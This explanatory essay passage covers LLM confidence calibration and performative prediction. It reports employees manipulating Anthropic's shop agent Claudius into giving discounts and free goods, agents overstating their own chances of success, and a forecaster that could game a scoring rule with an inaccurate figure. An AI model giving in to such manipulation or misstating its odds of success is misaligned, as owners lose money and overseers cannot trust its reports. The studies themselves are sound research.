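Both models had chosen 50, so the students who expected them to choose 0 were wrong by 50 points but still won. Any number below 50 wins against two opponents who both choose 50. Even 0 wins, because the target is then 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A good result against an opponent therefore does not show that the player predicted the opponent's choice accurately.

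### A shop run by a language model

In early 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and its partner Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them immediately tried to make it misbehave. Its good faith towards them cost the shop money.

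Customers talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to get their own prices reduced afterwards. Claudius gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube, and sold others for less than they had cost. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. However, it did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

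A shopkeeper can reasonably believe customers while most of their claims are true. Once people learn that false claims work, more of them make such claims, and the shopkeeper's trust becomes a mistake. The low fraud score became unreliable in much the same way when thieves learned to disguise their payments.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent, Claudius, ran a small shop, this time with newer models, better tools and revised instructions. Claudius became much better at ordinary business, and weeks that lost money largely disappeared. After the company added a second AI agent as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran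 on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. In one incident, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius believed it. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the shop in their own newsroom, also found ways to get free goods.

Anthropic made many changes during the same period, so it is hard to say which helped most. The company thinks making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before replying, was among the most useful. It also acknowledges that employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so part of the fall in discounts may reflect less pressure from customers rather than better resistance to it.

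Project Vend doesn't show whether a language model's stated probabilities are accurate, because Anthropic didn't publish any estimates from Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, of the chance that a customer was telling the truth or that a sale would make a profit. Claudius might have given a discount because it rated a false story as 94% likely to be true, or it might have rated the story as 20% likely and given the discount anyway. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice, but that could explain either case. Better predictions would help in the first case but not in the second, where Claudius already doubted the story.

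### Predicting people who try to be unpredictable

There is strong evidence that models can predict many human choices. The best-known example is Centaur, introduced by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices in tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure.

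This success is evidence against any claim that human behaviour is too irregular to predict. It also shows that a model fitted to real choices need not have the faults found in general-purpose chatbots. If people reject low offers or guess 29, the model can learn that from the data.

However, the people in those experiments made their choices before Centaur existed, so none of them could have been trying to defeat it. Keeping some participants out of the training data tests whether Centaur can predict other people who behave in the same way. This test has the same limit as the bank's test on held-out payments, which came from thieves who had not yet responded to the system.

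Rock-paper-scissors offers some evidence about people who have a reason to be unpredictable. A player who chooses each move at random, with equal probability, can't be exploited. People find this hard. They favour rock on the first move and tend to let the last result influence the next choice. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues fitted programs to games between people and bots, and the programs predicted people's moves better than chance, so having a reason to be unpredictable isn't enough to make someone unpredictable. But participants knew that the bots followed fixed strategies, which gave them more reason to look for the bots' patterns than to hide their own. People also differ. In the human data that Zheng and colleagues used, 36 of 90 players showed a statistically significant link between the last result and the next move. The other 54 didn't, although a weak pattern is easy to miss in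 a short series of games.

Suppose a system has learned that people playing rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time in a certain situation, so it gives rock a probability of 50%. A player who tries to defeat the system by rolling a die for every move will play rock only a third of the time, which makes the forecast about 17 percentage points too high. No system could predict this player's moves with better than one-third accuracy, but a well-calibrated system would report one third as its confidence.

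A player who knows how the system works can do more damage. If the system predicts rock, it will play paper, so the player chooses scissors and wins. The player then never chooses rock when the system rates it most likely, so the system's stated 50% probability is wrong every time until it learns from its losses. Researchers could test whether Centaur's accuracy extends to such people by showing participants its predictions and paying them for every choice it gets wrong.

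## How AI systems estimate their own chance of success

A system that plays rock-paper-scissors against someone can also forecast whether it will win the match. The forecast depends on both the system's prediction of the other player and its estimate of its own ability. Language models tend to overrate their own performance even on tasks with no opponent, though the size of the error varies widely.

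### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it. The model generates a figure, such as 85%, in the same way as any other text.

Researchers can also look at the probability the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the model answers C to a multiple-choice question, the probability it gave that letter can serve as its confidence in the answer. This only works if the company that runs the model makes the probabilities available, and some companies don't.

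A third method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and count how often it gives each answer. If 17 of 20 replies name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 85%.

Agreement across repeated replies, stated confidence and token probability can differ because they measure different things. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all 20 replies, which gives a confidence of 100%, yet its stated confidence may be only 70% because people usually write cautiously about that topic. Even when a model reliably gives the right answer, each phrasing may get a low token probability because there are a dozen ways to phrase it.

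Token probabilities also mean less when a model writes out its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends by naming C as the answer, the model is almost certain to write C next, however poor the reasoning was (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*).

In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidence figures stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reports that models stated different levels of confidence depending on whether they were told to answer as an expert or a layperson, although their accuracy stayed the same.

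The best method depends on the purpose. Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in three models and found the two about equally well calibrated, with the stated figures often slightly better. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) reports that token-based measures are usually better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These findings are compatible because calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are different properties. Like the constant 10.3% forecast of fraud, a model's figures can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find the mistakes. A model that gives 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

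Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often score it as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

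In one of the sets, the researchers varied the difficulty while keeping the question the same. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and the model guessed the age at death and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supplied the true chance. The models stated higher chances for wider ranges, but the increase was too small. For guesses within one year, they stated 34% on average when the true figure was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81% when the true figure was 92%.

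Not all models are overconfident, however. On the same questions, five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, estimated their chance of success at 53.5% on average, and their actual success rate was 54.2%. The other six estimated 66.5% on average but succeeded 52.8% of the time. But 20 years is clearly an easier target than one, so the difficulty of these questions is easier to judge than the difficulty of a programming task, which is less clear from its description.

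### Forecasts before and during a task

An agent may take many steps to complete a task, so its owner would like to know how likely it is to succeed before it starts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first showed models 1,140 short programming problems and asked how likely they were to solve each one. The models attempted the problems separately. All of them predicted more successes than they achieved, although most could tell to some extent which problems they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell as capability rose.

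In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. If the model accepted a contract, it gained $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers chose the problems so that a model could solve about half of them. The model stated its chance of success before accepting or declining each contract.

If $p$ is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

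$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 1 = 2p - 1,$$

so a model that wants to maximise its average profit should accept whenever $p$ is above 50%. Suppose it states 70% for each of 100 contracts but will succeed on only 40. It expects to earn $40 and accepts them all. It then earns $40, pays $60 in penalties and ends up $20 worse off than if it had declined everything. The rule was sound, and with the correct figure of 40% it would have told the model to decline.

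Barkan and colleagues found much the same fault in their models, which overestimated their chances of success but made roughly rational decisions given those estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The thresholds were generally higher than 50%, which indicates some aversion to risk.

The experiment shows that the models' stated estimates predict their decisions well, but it is weaker evidence that the models are rational. The researchers used each model's own thresholds to work out how much it valued money. For any thresholds between 0 and 100%, their method produces a valuation in which more money is always better. The models also gave the estimate and the decision in one reply, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree.

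Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned about nothing. The successful models improved mainly by declining more contracts, and only slightly by getting better at picking problems they could solve. All the models still overestimated their chances of success after nine contracts.

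In a third experiment, ten models repaired faults in real software, using up to 70 actions per task, and gave a new estimate after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The reasoning models did no better than the others, although such models had done well on the life-table questions.

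### Judging finished work and looking for faults

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 tasks from a difficult collection of software repairs. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, could read the code but not change it. It estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the first agent had produced a patch (a proposed change to the code). In another version, the second agent had to search the finished patch for faults before giving its estimate.

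Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident. Its reviewers gave finished patches an average 77% chance of being correct, but only 22% were. If the agent had taken $1 contracts like those of Barkan and colleagues, it would have expected to earn 54 cents per task but would have lost an average of 56 cents.

The table shows how far the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate, in percentage points.

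| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Ordinary review | Fault-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 39 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 |

Seeing the finished patch did not clearly help the reviewers tell good work from bad. All three models did this slightly worse after an ordinary review than before the work began, though differences this small could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on a technical name it could not look up. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

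The estimates made during the work fell as it went on. Claude's fell from 58% to 17%, ending below its true success rate, and they fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Barkan and colleagues, who had seen confidence rise in the Sonnet models, asked the working agent about its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read a record of the work. The studies also used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

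Looking for faults cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one example, an ordinary reviewer gave a small, sensible-looking patch an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Looking for faults raised the cost of a review from 23 cents to 52.

When most patches fail, lowering the estimates improves calibration even if the reviewer finds no faults. This seems to be all that happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, which suggests that their reviews found real faults. But 100 tasks are too few to be confident in either result.

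Even the fault-finding estimates were poor forecasts. Their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

### Differences between models on the same tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks came from two collections, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, and required typing commands into a computer's terminal, for example to configure a system or process data. Each model estimated its chance of success on each task from the description alone, then attempted the task 32 times.

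| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. An operator who saw only the 88% could not have told whether it came from the model that usually succeeded or the one that always failed.

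Size alone does not determine overconfidence. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training, yet it was less overconfident on TBLite. The two made similar forecasts, about 77% and 80%, and the difference arose mainly because Tmax-9B solved more tasks. GLM-5.2's advantage may not hold for large models in general, because the study includes only one large model and Barkan and colleagues found no general tendency for more capable models to forecast better.

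### Debates in which both sides expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates among ten language models on six policy questions. Each model wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The models wrote their openings before seeing the other side's case. In later rounds, they could read all earlier speeches but not the opponent's current one.

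When only one debater can win, the two debaters' chances of winning, estimated from the same information, can add up to at most 100%. If two debaters have seen the same evidence and each claims a 75% chance of winning, they can't both be right.

Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling such pairs of claims logically impossible, because in a single debate each side lacks the other's latest speech and might have good reason for optimism. Averaging over many debates avoids this problem. In 60 debates, 120 debaters share 60 wins, so the average success rate is exactly 50%. Calibrated forecasts must therefore also average 50%, however much the debaters differ in skill or information.

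The models' average estimates of their chance of winning a debate were well above 50% and rose with each speech. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. In some of these debates, they first told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
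| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with a stated chance of winning above 75%. The debater who is winning should become more confident, and the other should become correspondingly less confident.

Testing calibration ordinarily requires someone to find out which answers were right. Here, half the debaters win whatever the topic, so no judge is needed to show that the models were overconfident on average, and a hard set of questions can't explain their overconfidence. KataGo's win estimates failed badly in positions that hardly ever occur in normal play, whereas these models overestimated their chances on average in ordinary debates.

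The study can't show whether the more confident debater won more often, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models were also told to think of their figures as bets in dollars, which may have affected some answers. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old, so newer ones may do better.

Prasad and Nguyen tried a remedy similar to the search for faults. When they told models to consider why the opponent might win, average confidence rose only from 67% to 70% over the debate. The instruction prevented most of the increase, but the final figure was still 20 points too high.

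### Comparison with people

People overrate themselves in contests too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', which may mean the students paid more attention to the particular debate.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on the same tasks. In one experiment, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. They predicted their scores beforehand and estimated them again afterwards, without learning the correct answers. Each chatbot did the task 30 times.

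| | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became more accurate after they had played, while those of both chatbots became much worse. ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses did somewhat separate right guesses from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.76, close to the 0.79 for people. However, ChatGPT failed to use that information to give a sensible estimate of how many guesses were right in total.

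Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's article about the study, reports that both people and chatbots tended to overrate themselves. Two other experiments gave more mixed results. In predicting American football games, people were slightly underconfident, ChatGPT was well calibrated and Google's Bard was only marginally overconfident. For the Oscars, people expected to get 4.3 of 9 categories right and got 3.7, while Gemini's estimate and its score were both 6.1. These predictions concerned other people's success, and the researchers supplied plenty of relevant facts, such as each team's record. However, the chatbots made few forecasts, and those forecasts date from 2023 and 2024.

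Nobody knows exactly why models overrate themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that models may fail to detect their mistakes, or may have information about a likely mistake but sound confident anyway because developers trained them to please. Michael and colleagues also suggest that if users prefer confident answers, training on users' ratings may teach models to state higher confidence. Models would need better ways to detect errors if the first explanation is right, and training that rewards honest doubt if the second is. The first explanation only partly fits ChatGPT's results in the sketching game, since its confidence was usually lower for the guesses it got wrong.

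### Forecasts against people who resist

None of these studies checked how accurately an agent predicts its success against people who are trying to make it fail. The debates come closest, but the opponents were other language models and no reliable judge decided who won. Any conclusion about predictions of success against human opponents is therefore an inference from easier or different cases.

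AI systems may be more overconfident against people who try to defeat them. In the life-table questions and the terminal tasks, models lowered their estimates too little as the task became harder, and a capable opponent makes a task harder. Suppose an agent that asks companies for refunds states an 85% chance of success and succeeds 75% of the time. If staff learn to refuse it, its success rate might fall to 40% while its stated chance falls only to 70%. Its overconfidence would then grow from 10 percentage points to 30.

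But a warning might correct much of this. In the debates, models that learned their true chance of winning started with the right confidence on average, and models told they faced a highly skilled opponent gained less confidence during the debate. A strong enough warning could make an agent underconfident, as Claude's reviewers became late in the software tasks.

To test whether an agent can predict its success against people trying to defeat it, researchers could record its forecast before each encounter and pay people to make it fail, much as Björkegren and colleagues paid Kenyans to game a scoring rule. They would need to let the same people try repeatedly and check early and late forecasts separately, because an agent that is well calibrated in the first encounter may be badly overconfident by the fiftieth.

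## Whether a prediction can stay accurate once people react to it

People can react to an AI system's stated probabilities as well as to its decisions. If a navigation service reports a 94% chance of a traffic jam on a bridge, some drivers will take another route, and the jam may never form. A prediction is self-defeating if making it, or acting on it, makes the predicted event less likely.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible because people react to them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his reasoning in their survey *Performative Prediction*, any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern saw this as a basic difference between predicting social events and predicting natural ones, since a weather report doesn't change a storm's course.

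But a forecaster who knows how people will react could allow for the reaction in advance. Morgenstern's pessimism is justified only if no forecast would be right once people reacted to it.

### A figure that allows for the reaction

Let $r(p)$ be the true probability of an event once the forecaster has announced the probability $p$. Researchers call $r$ the response function. For the bridge, it might be

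$$r(p) = 1 - 0.5p.$$

A jam is certain if the service announces 0%, and each 10 points added to the announced figure cuts the chance by 5 points. Announcing 94% makes the true chance 53%, so the forecast is 41 points too high. Announcing 53% would also be wrong, because fewer drivers would stay away and the chance would rise to 73.5%. An accurate figure $p$ has to equal the chance of a jam after it is announced, so $p = 1 - 0.5p$, which gives $p = 2/3$. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

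In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction, one that people hear, can come true. They studied market prices, and in the same year Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. All three concluded that an accurate public prediction exists whenever people's response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announced figure never makes the outcome jump.

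For a single probability, the proof uses the gap $r(p) - p$. The gap can't be negative at $p = 0$, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at $p = 1$, because no probability is above 1. If the gap is continuous, it must therefore equal zero somewhere from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$. For the bridge, the gap is $1 - 1.5p$, which falls from 1 to −0.5 and equals zero at $p = 2/3$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result when a forecaster announces many figures at once.

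The proof shows that an accurate figure exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing the whole response function, including how much people believe the forecast. If disbelief halves the drivers' response, then $r(p) = 1 - 0.25p$ and the accurate figure is 80%. If the service assumes full belief and announces two-thirds, jams will occur 83% of the time.

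A response function can also have several fixed points. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, from people who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If a forecaster announces a 2% chance of a run, the forecast may be accurate because depositors stay calm. A forecast of 95% may be just as accurate because they rush to withdraw their money. A forecaster who considers only accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer the first announcement, even though it is much better for depositors.

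Even a forecaster who knows the only fixed point may score better by announcing something else. *Proper scoring rules* in general reward honest forecasts when forecasts have no effect, but *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that this can fail when they do. The Brier score is one such rule. For the bridge, its expected value is

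$$(p - r(p))^2 + r(p)(1 - r(p)) = 2p^2 - 2.5p + 1.$$

The expected Brier score is lowest at $p$ = 62.5%, when the true chance of a jam is 68.75%. This forecast is about 6 points too low, but announcing it makes a jam slightly more likely than at the fixed point, and therefore easier to predict. The improvement in score is small (0.219 against 0.222), but a system trained only to minimise its Brier score would still learn to announce the inaccurate figure.

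### When the response jumps

Many decisions depend on a cut-off, which can make the response to a prediction discontinuous. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a threshold. For example, a student might have a 30% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and counsellors might help anyone whose announced chance is below 50%. Any announcement below 50% would then make the true chance 80%, and any announcement of 50% or more would make it 30%, so no announced figure would be accurate.

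Continuity guarantees that an accurate figure exists, but a jump doesn't always rule one out. If help raised the student's chance only from 30% to 40%, announcing 40% would bring help and be correct.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think the 1954 results rarely apply because continuous reactions are unrealistic. This criticism seems too strong for large crowds. If each of 10,000 drivers has a different threshold for avoiding the bridge, the total response changes in steps too small to matter. The criticism is stronger when one institution applies a single cut-off, or when the forecast is about one person.

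In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found another limit. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### An opponent who reads the forecast

An opponent can create the worst kind of jump by reading each forecast and doing the opposite. Statisticians reached this case while debating Bayesian forecasters, who start with a probability for every possible sequence of events. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that such forecasters must be certain of their own long-run calibration. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) showed that no such forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence. Dawid gave a different proof the same year.

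Their counterexample fits a shop that publishes the probability of a theft every morning. The shop's method is deterministic, which means that the same past record always leads to the same figure. A thief steals on day $t$ exactly when the announced probability $p_t$ is below one half:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } p_t \geq 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The thief can read the figure or, if he knows the method and the record, calculate it himself. The shop's forecasts then fail as follows:

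1. Sort the days into those with a figure below 50% and those with a figure of 50% or more.
2. On the low-figure days a theft always happens. The observed frequency is 100%, so the forecasts are on average more than 50 points too low.
3. On the high-figure days a theft never happens. The observed frequency is 0%, so the forecasts are on average at least 50 points too high.
4. Every day belongs to one of the two groups, so at least one group keeps growing for as long as the shop makes forecasts. The error in that group never shrinks, however the shop revises its figures in the light of experience.

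A test that pooled all the days could miss this. If the shop alternates between forecasts of 49% and 51%, a theft happens every other day, so the average forecast and the overall frequency of theft are both 50%. But a theft follows every forecast of 49% and no forecast of 51%. An employee who noticed the pattern could predict the thefts perfectly, as long as the thief didn't learn her predictions.

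In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) argues that such sequences of events are not rare. He uses a game in which two players take turns extending the record by as many days as they like. One wants the forecasting method to be calibrated, and the other wants to spoil its calibration. The spoiler always wins because, on each turn, she can follow the thief's rule until the average error in one of the two groups reaches 25 points, whatever the other player has added.

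Failure of calibration is typical in this mathematical sense, even though a Bayesian forecaster gives it a probability of zero. We can't infer from either fact how often a real shop will meet such a thief. But in Belot's game, an opponent can ruin calibration without controlling every day, as long as her turns can last long enough to outweigh the record so far. The game also gives us a reason to distrust a forecaster's certainty about its own calibration.

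### Keeping the draw secret

The thief's rule works because he knows on which side of 50% the figure will fall. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who picks figures at random can be calibrated whatever the opponent does. Gupta and Ramdas describe the setup in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022). Each day the forecaster sets the odds of picking each possible figure. The opponent knows the method, the past record and that day's odds, but must act before seeing which figure is drawn.

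The test looks at each figure separately. If the forecaster has announced the figure $M_i$ on $N_i$ of $T$ days, and the event happened on a share $f_i$ of those days, the calibration error is

$$\sum_i \frac{N_i}{T}\,|M_i - f_i|.$$

In the long run, the method brings the expected error down to a small tolerance that the forecaster chooses beforehand.

Even a crude version helps the shop. The shop picks each forecast at random from 49% and 51%, with odds of 51 to 49 that favor 49% one day and 51% the next. The thief steals on the days that favor 49%. Thefts then follow 51% of the 49% forecasts and 49% of the 51% forecasts. Each figure is off by 2 points, compared with 51 points when the thief could see the figures themselves.

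Foster later found a more systematic version, which Gupta and Ramdas adapt. The forecaster keeps a separate record for each figure. If the event has followed some figure about as often as that figure predicts, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring figures where the event has followed the lower one too often and the upper one too seldom. The forecaster announces one of these two at random. If the event happens, it improves the upper figure's record, and if it doesn't happen, it improves the lower figure's. The opponent can't tell which record today's outcome will be added to, so he can't reliably choose the harmful outcome.

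An opponent who sees the odds still has some power. V'yugin (*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, 2008) proved that if the possible figures stay a fixed distance apart, the opponent can repeatedly bring the average error back to at least a quarter of that distance. If the figures are one percentage point apart, that error is a quarter of a point, which few shops would notice.

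The thief gains much more from seeing the actual draw. As Belot notes, a thief who waits for the announced figure doesn't care how the forecaster chose it. He steals if it is below 50%, and the errors return to about 50 points. Foster and Vohra's result therefore doesn't protect a forecast that the opponent reads before acting. To get that protection, the shop would have to withhold its morning figures until the evening.

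Gupta and Ramdas propose a method that works without randomness, even when the opponent sees everything. The forecaster announces a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%. If the event happens, the day counts as a forecast of 51%, and if not, as a forecast of 49%. With 50 possible figures and a tolerance of one point, the remaining calibration error after $T$ days is at most $50/T$, or half a point after 10,000 days. The method places no new limits on the thief, and much of the improvement comes from the grading, which always uses the end of the range closer to the outcome.

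### Accurate prediction under gentler tests

The forecaster can also announce a single figure publicly and pass a weaker test. The thief defeats the shop under a test that judges 49% days separately from 51% days. A weaker test gives each day a weight that changes gradually with the forecast. If the shop alternates between 49.99% and 50.01%, a theft still follows every lower figure and no higher one. But the weaker test gives both kinds of day almost the same weight, so the errors of 50 points in opposite directions cancel. Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, use public forecasts from a deterministic method that passes a weaker test of calibration.

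Perdomo uses related methods to answer Morgenstern's question. In his model, a system sees the details $x$ of a case and announces $p$. The outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, can depend on $x$ and $p$ in any way, including jumps. The tests are functions $c(x,p)$ with values between −1 and 1, and the system passes if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\,\right| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } c \text{ in a chosen set}.$$

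A test that always equals 1 checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. A test that equals 1 for students at one school and 0 for everyone else makes the same comparison for just those students.

Perdomo proves that a system can learn to pass any finite set of tests that are continuous in the forecast $p$, without knowing in advance how people will respond to its forecasts. In many cases this takes about as much data and computing as ordinary prediction, where forecasts have no effect on outcomes. For 10 tests and a million observed cases, his formula limits the error to 1.2 percentage points on every test, with 95% probability. The guarantee is weaker for small groups because each test averages over all cases. If a school has 5% of the students, forecasts for those students could still be off by about 25 points on average.

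To choose a forecast $p$ for a new case, the method takes its past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts, weights them by similarity, and searches for a $p$ at which they add up to zero. The weighted sum changes continuously with $p$, so if it is positive at one end of the scale and negative at the other, it must cross zero. If it doesn't change sign in the required way, announcing 0% or 100% is safe. This resembles the 1954 argument, except that the tests must be continuous rather than people's reactions, which can jump by any amount.

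While the system is learning, the guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each figure and keeps changing tactics. The finished system randomly picks one of the rules it used during learning, and outcomes may depend on the figure it announces. But the finished system's guarantee assumes that the response function and the mix of cases stay the same. It also covers only changes in outcomes, so it doesn't apply when a thief changes the recorded details $x$ by disguising a payment.

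The results differ mainly in what the opponent sees and how strict the test is.

| Forecast | What the opponent sees before acting | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure from a deterministic method | The figure, or the method and past record | Frequency on days below 50% and on days at 50% or more | Fails |
| Random figure | Method, past record and today's odds | Frequency for each figure, within a tolerance | Passes |
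| Random figure | The actual draw as well | The same | Fails |
| Narrow range | Both ends of the range | Frequency for each figure, using the nearer end | Passes |
| Single figure from Perdomo's learning method | The figure | A chosen set of tests that change gradually with the figure | Passes |

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecaster can pass these tests while telling people almost nothing, just as the constant 10.3% forecast of fraud was calibrated but useless. Perchet (2018) observes in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences* that a strategic forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert.

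The school counsellors show how the same thing happens when people react. No single figure was accurate for a student whose chance of graduating is 80% with help and 30% without. A system could instead announce 49.9% for 40% of such students and 50% for the rest. The first group gets help and the second doesn't, so the overall graduation rate is

$$0.4 \times 80\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 50\%.$$

The system passes the lenient tests almost perfectly. But its forecasts for the two groups differ by only 0.1 percentage points, while the groups' chances of graduating differ by 50 percentage points. A parent who reads "50%" can't tell which group their child is in.

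Perdomo's own example is more troubling, because a much better forecast is available. The true probability is one percentage point above the announced figure if that figure is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. An example would be a bank run that happens about as often as depositors hear it will. Suppose a forecaster switches at random, with equal odds, between 50% and a figure just above it. If the two figures are close enough, the forecaster passes every bounded test that is continuous in the figure, to within any chosen tolerance. The average squared error is about 0.25, and because the forecast is almost the same every time, it explains none of the variation in outcomes.

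A forecaster who always announced 0% would have a squared error of 0.01, because runs would then happen only 1% of the time. Always announcing 100% would give the same error, because runs would then happen 99% of the time. The calibrated forecaster's error is 25 times as large, about the worst any fixed announcement could produce. A forecaster judged only on accuracy could therefore do equally well by causing the panic or by preventing it.

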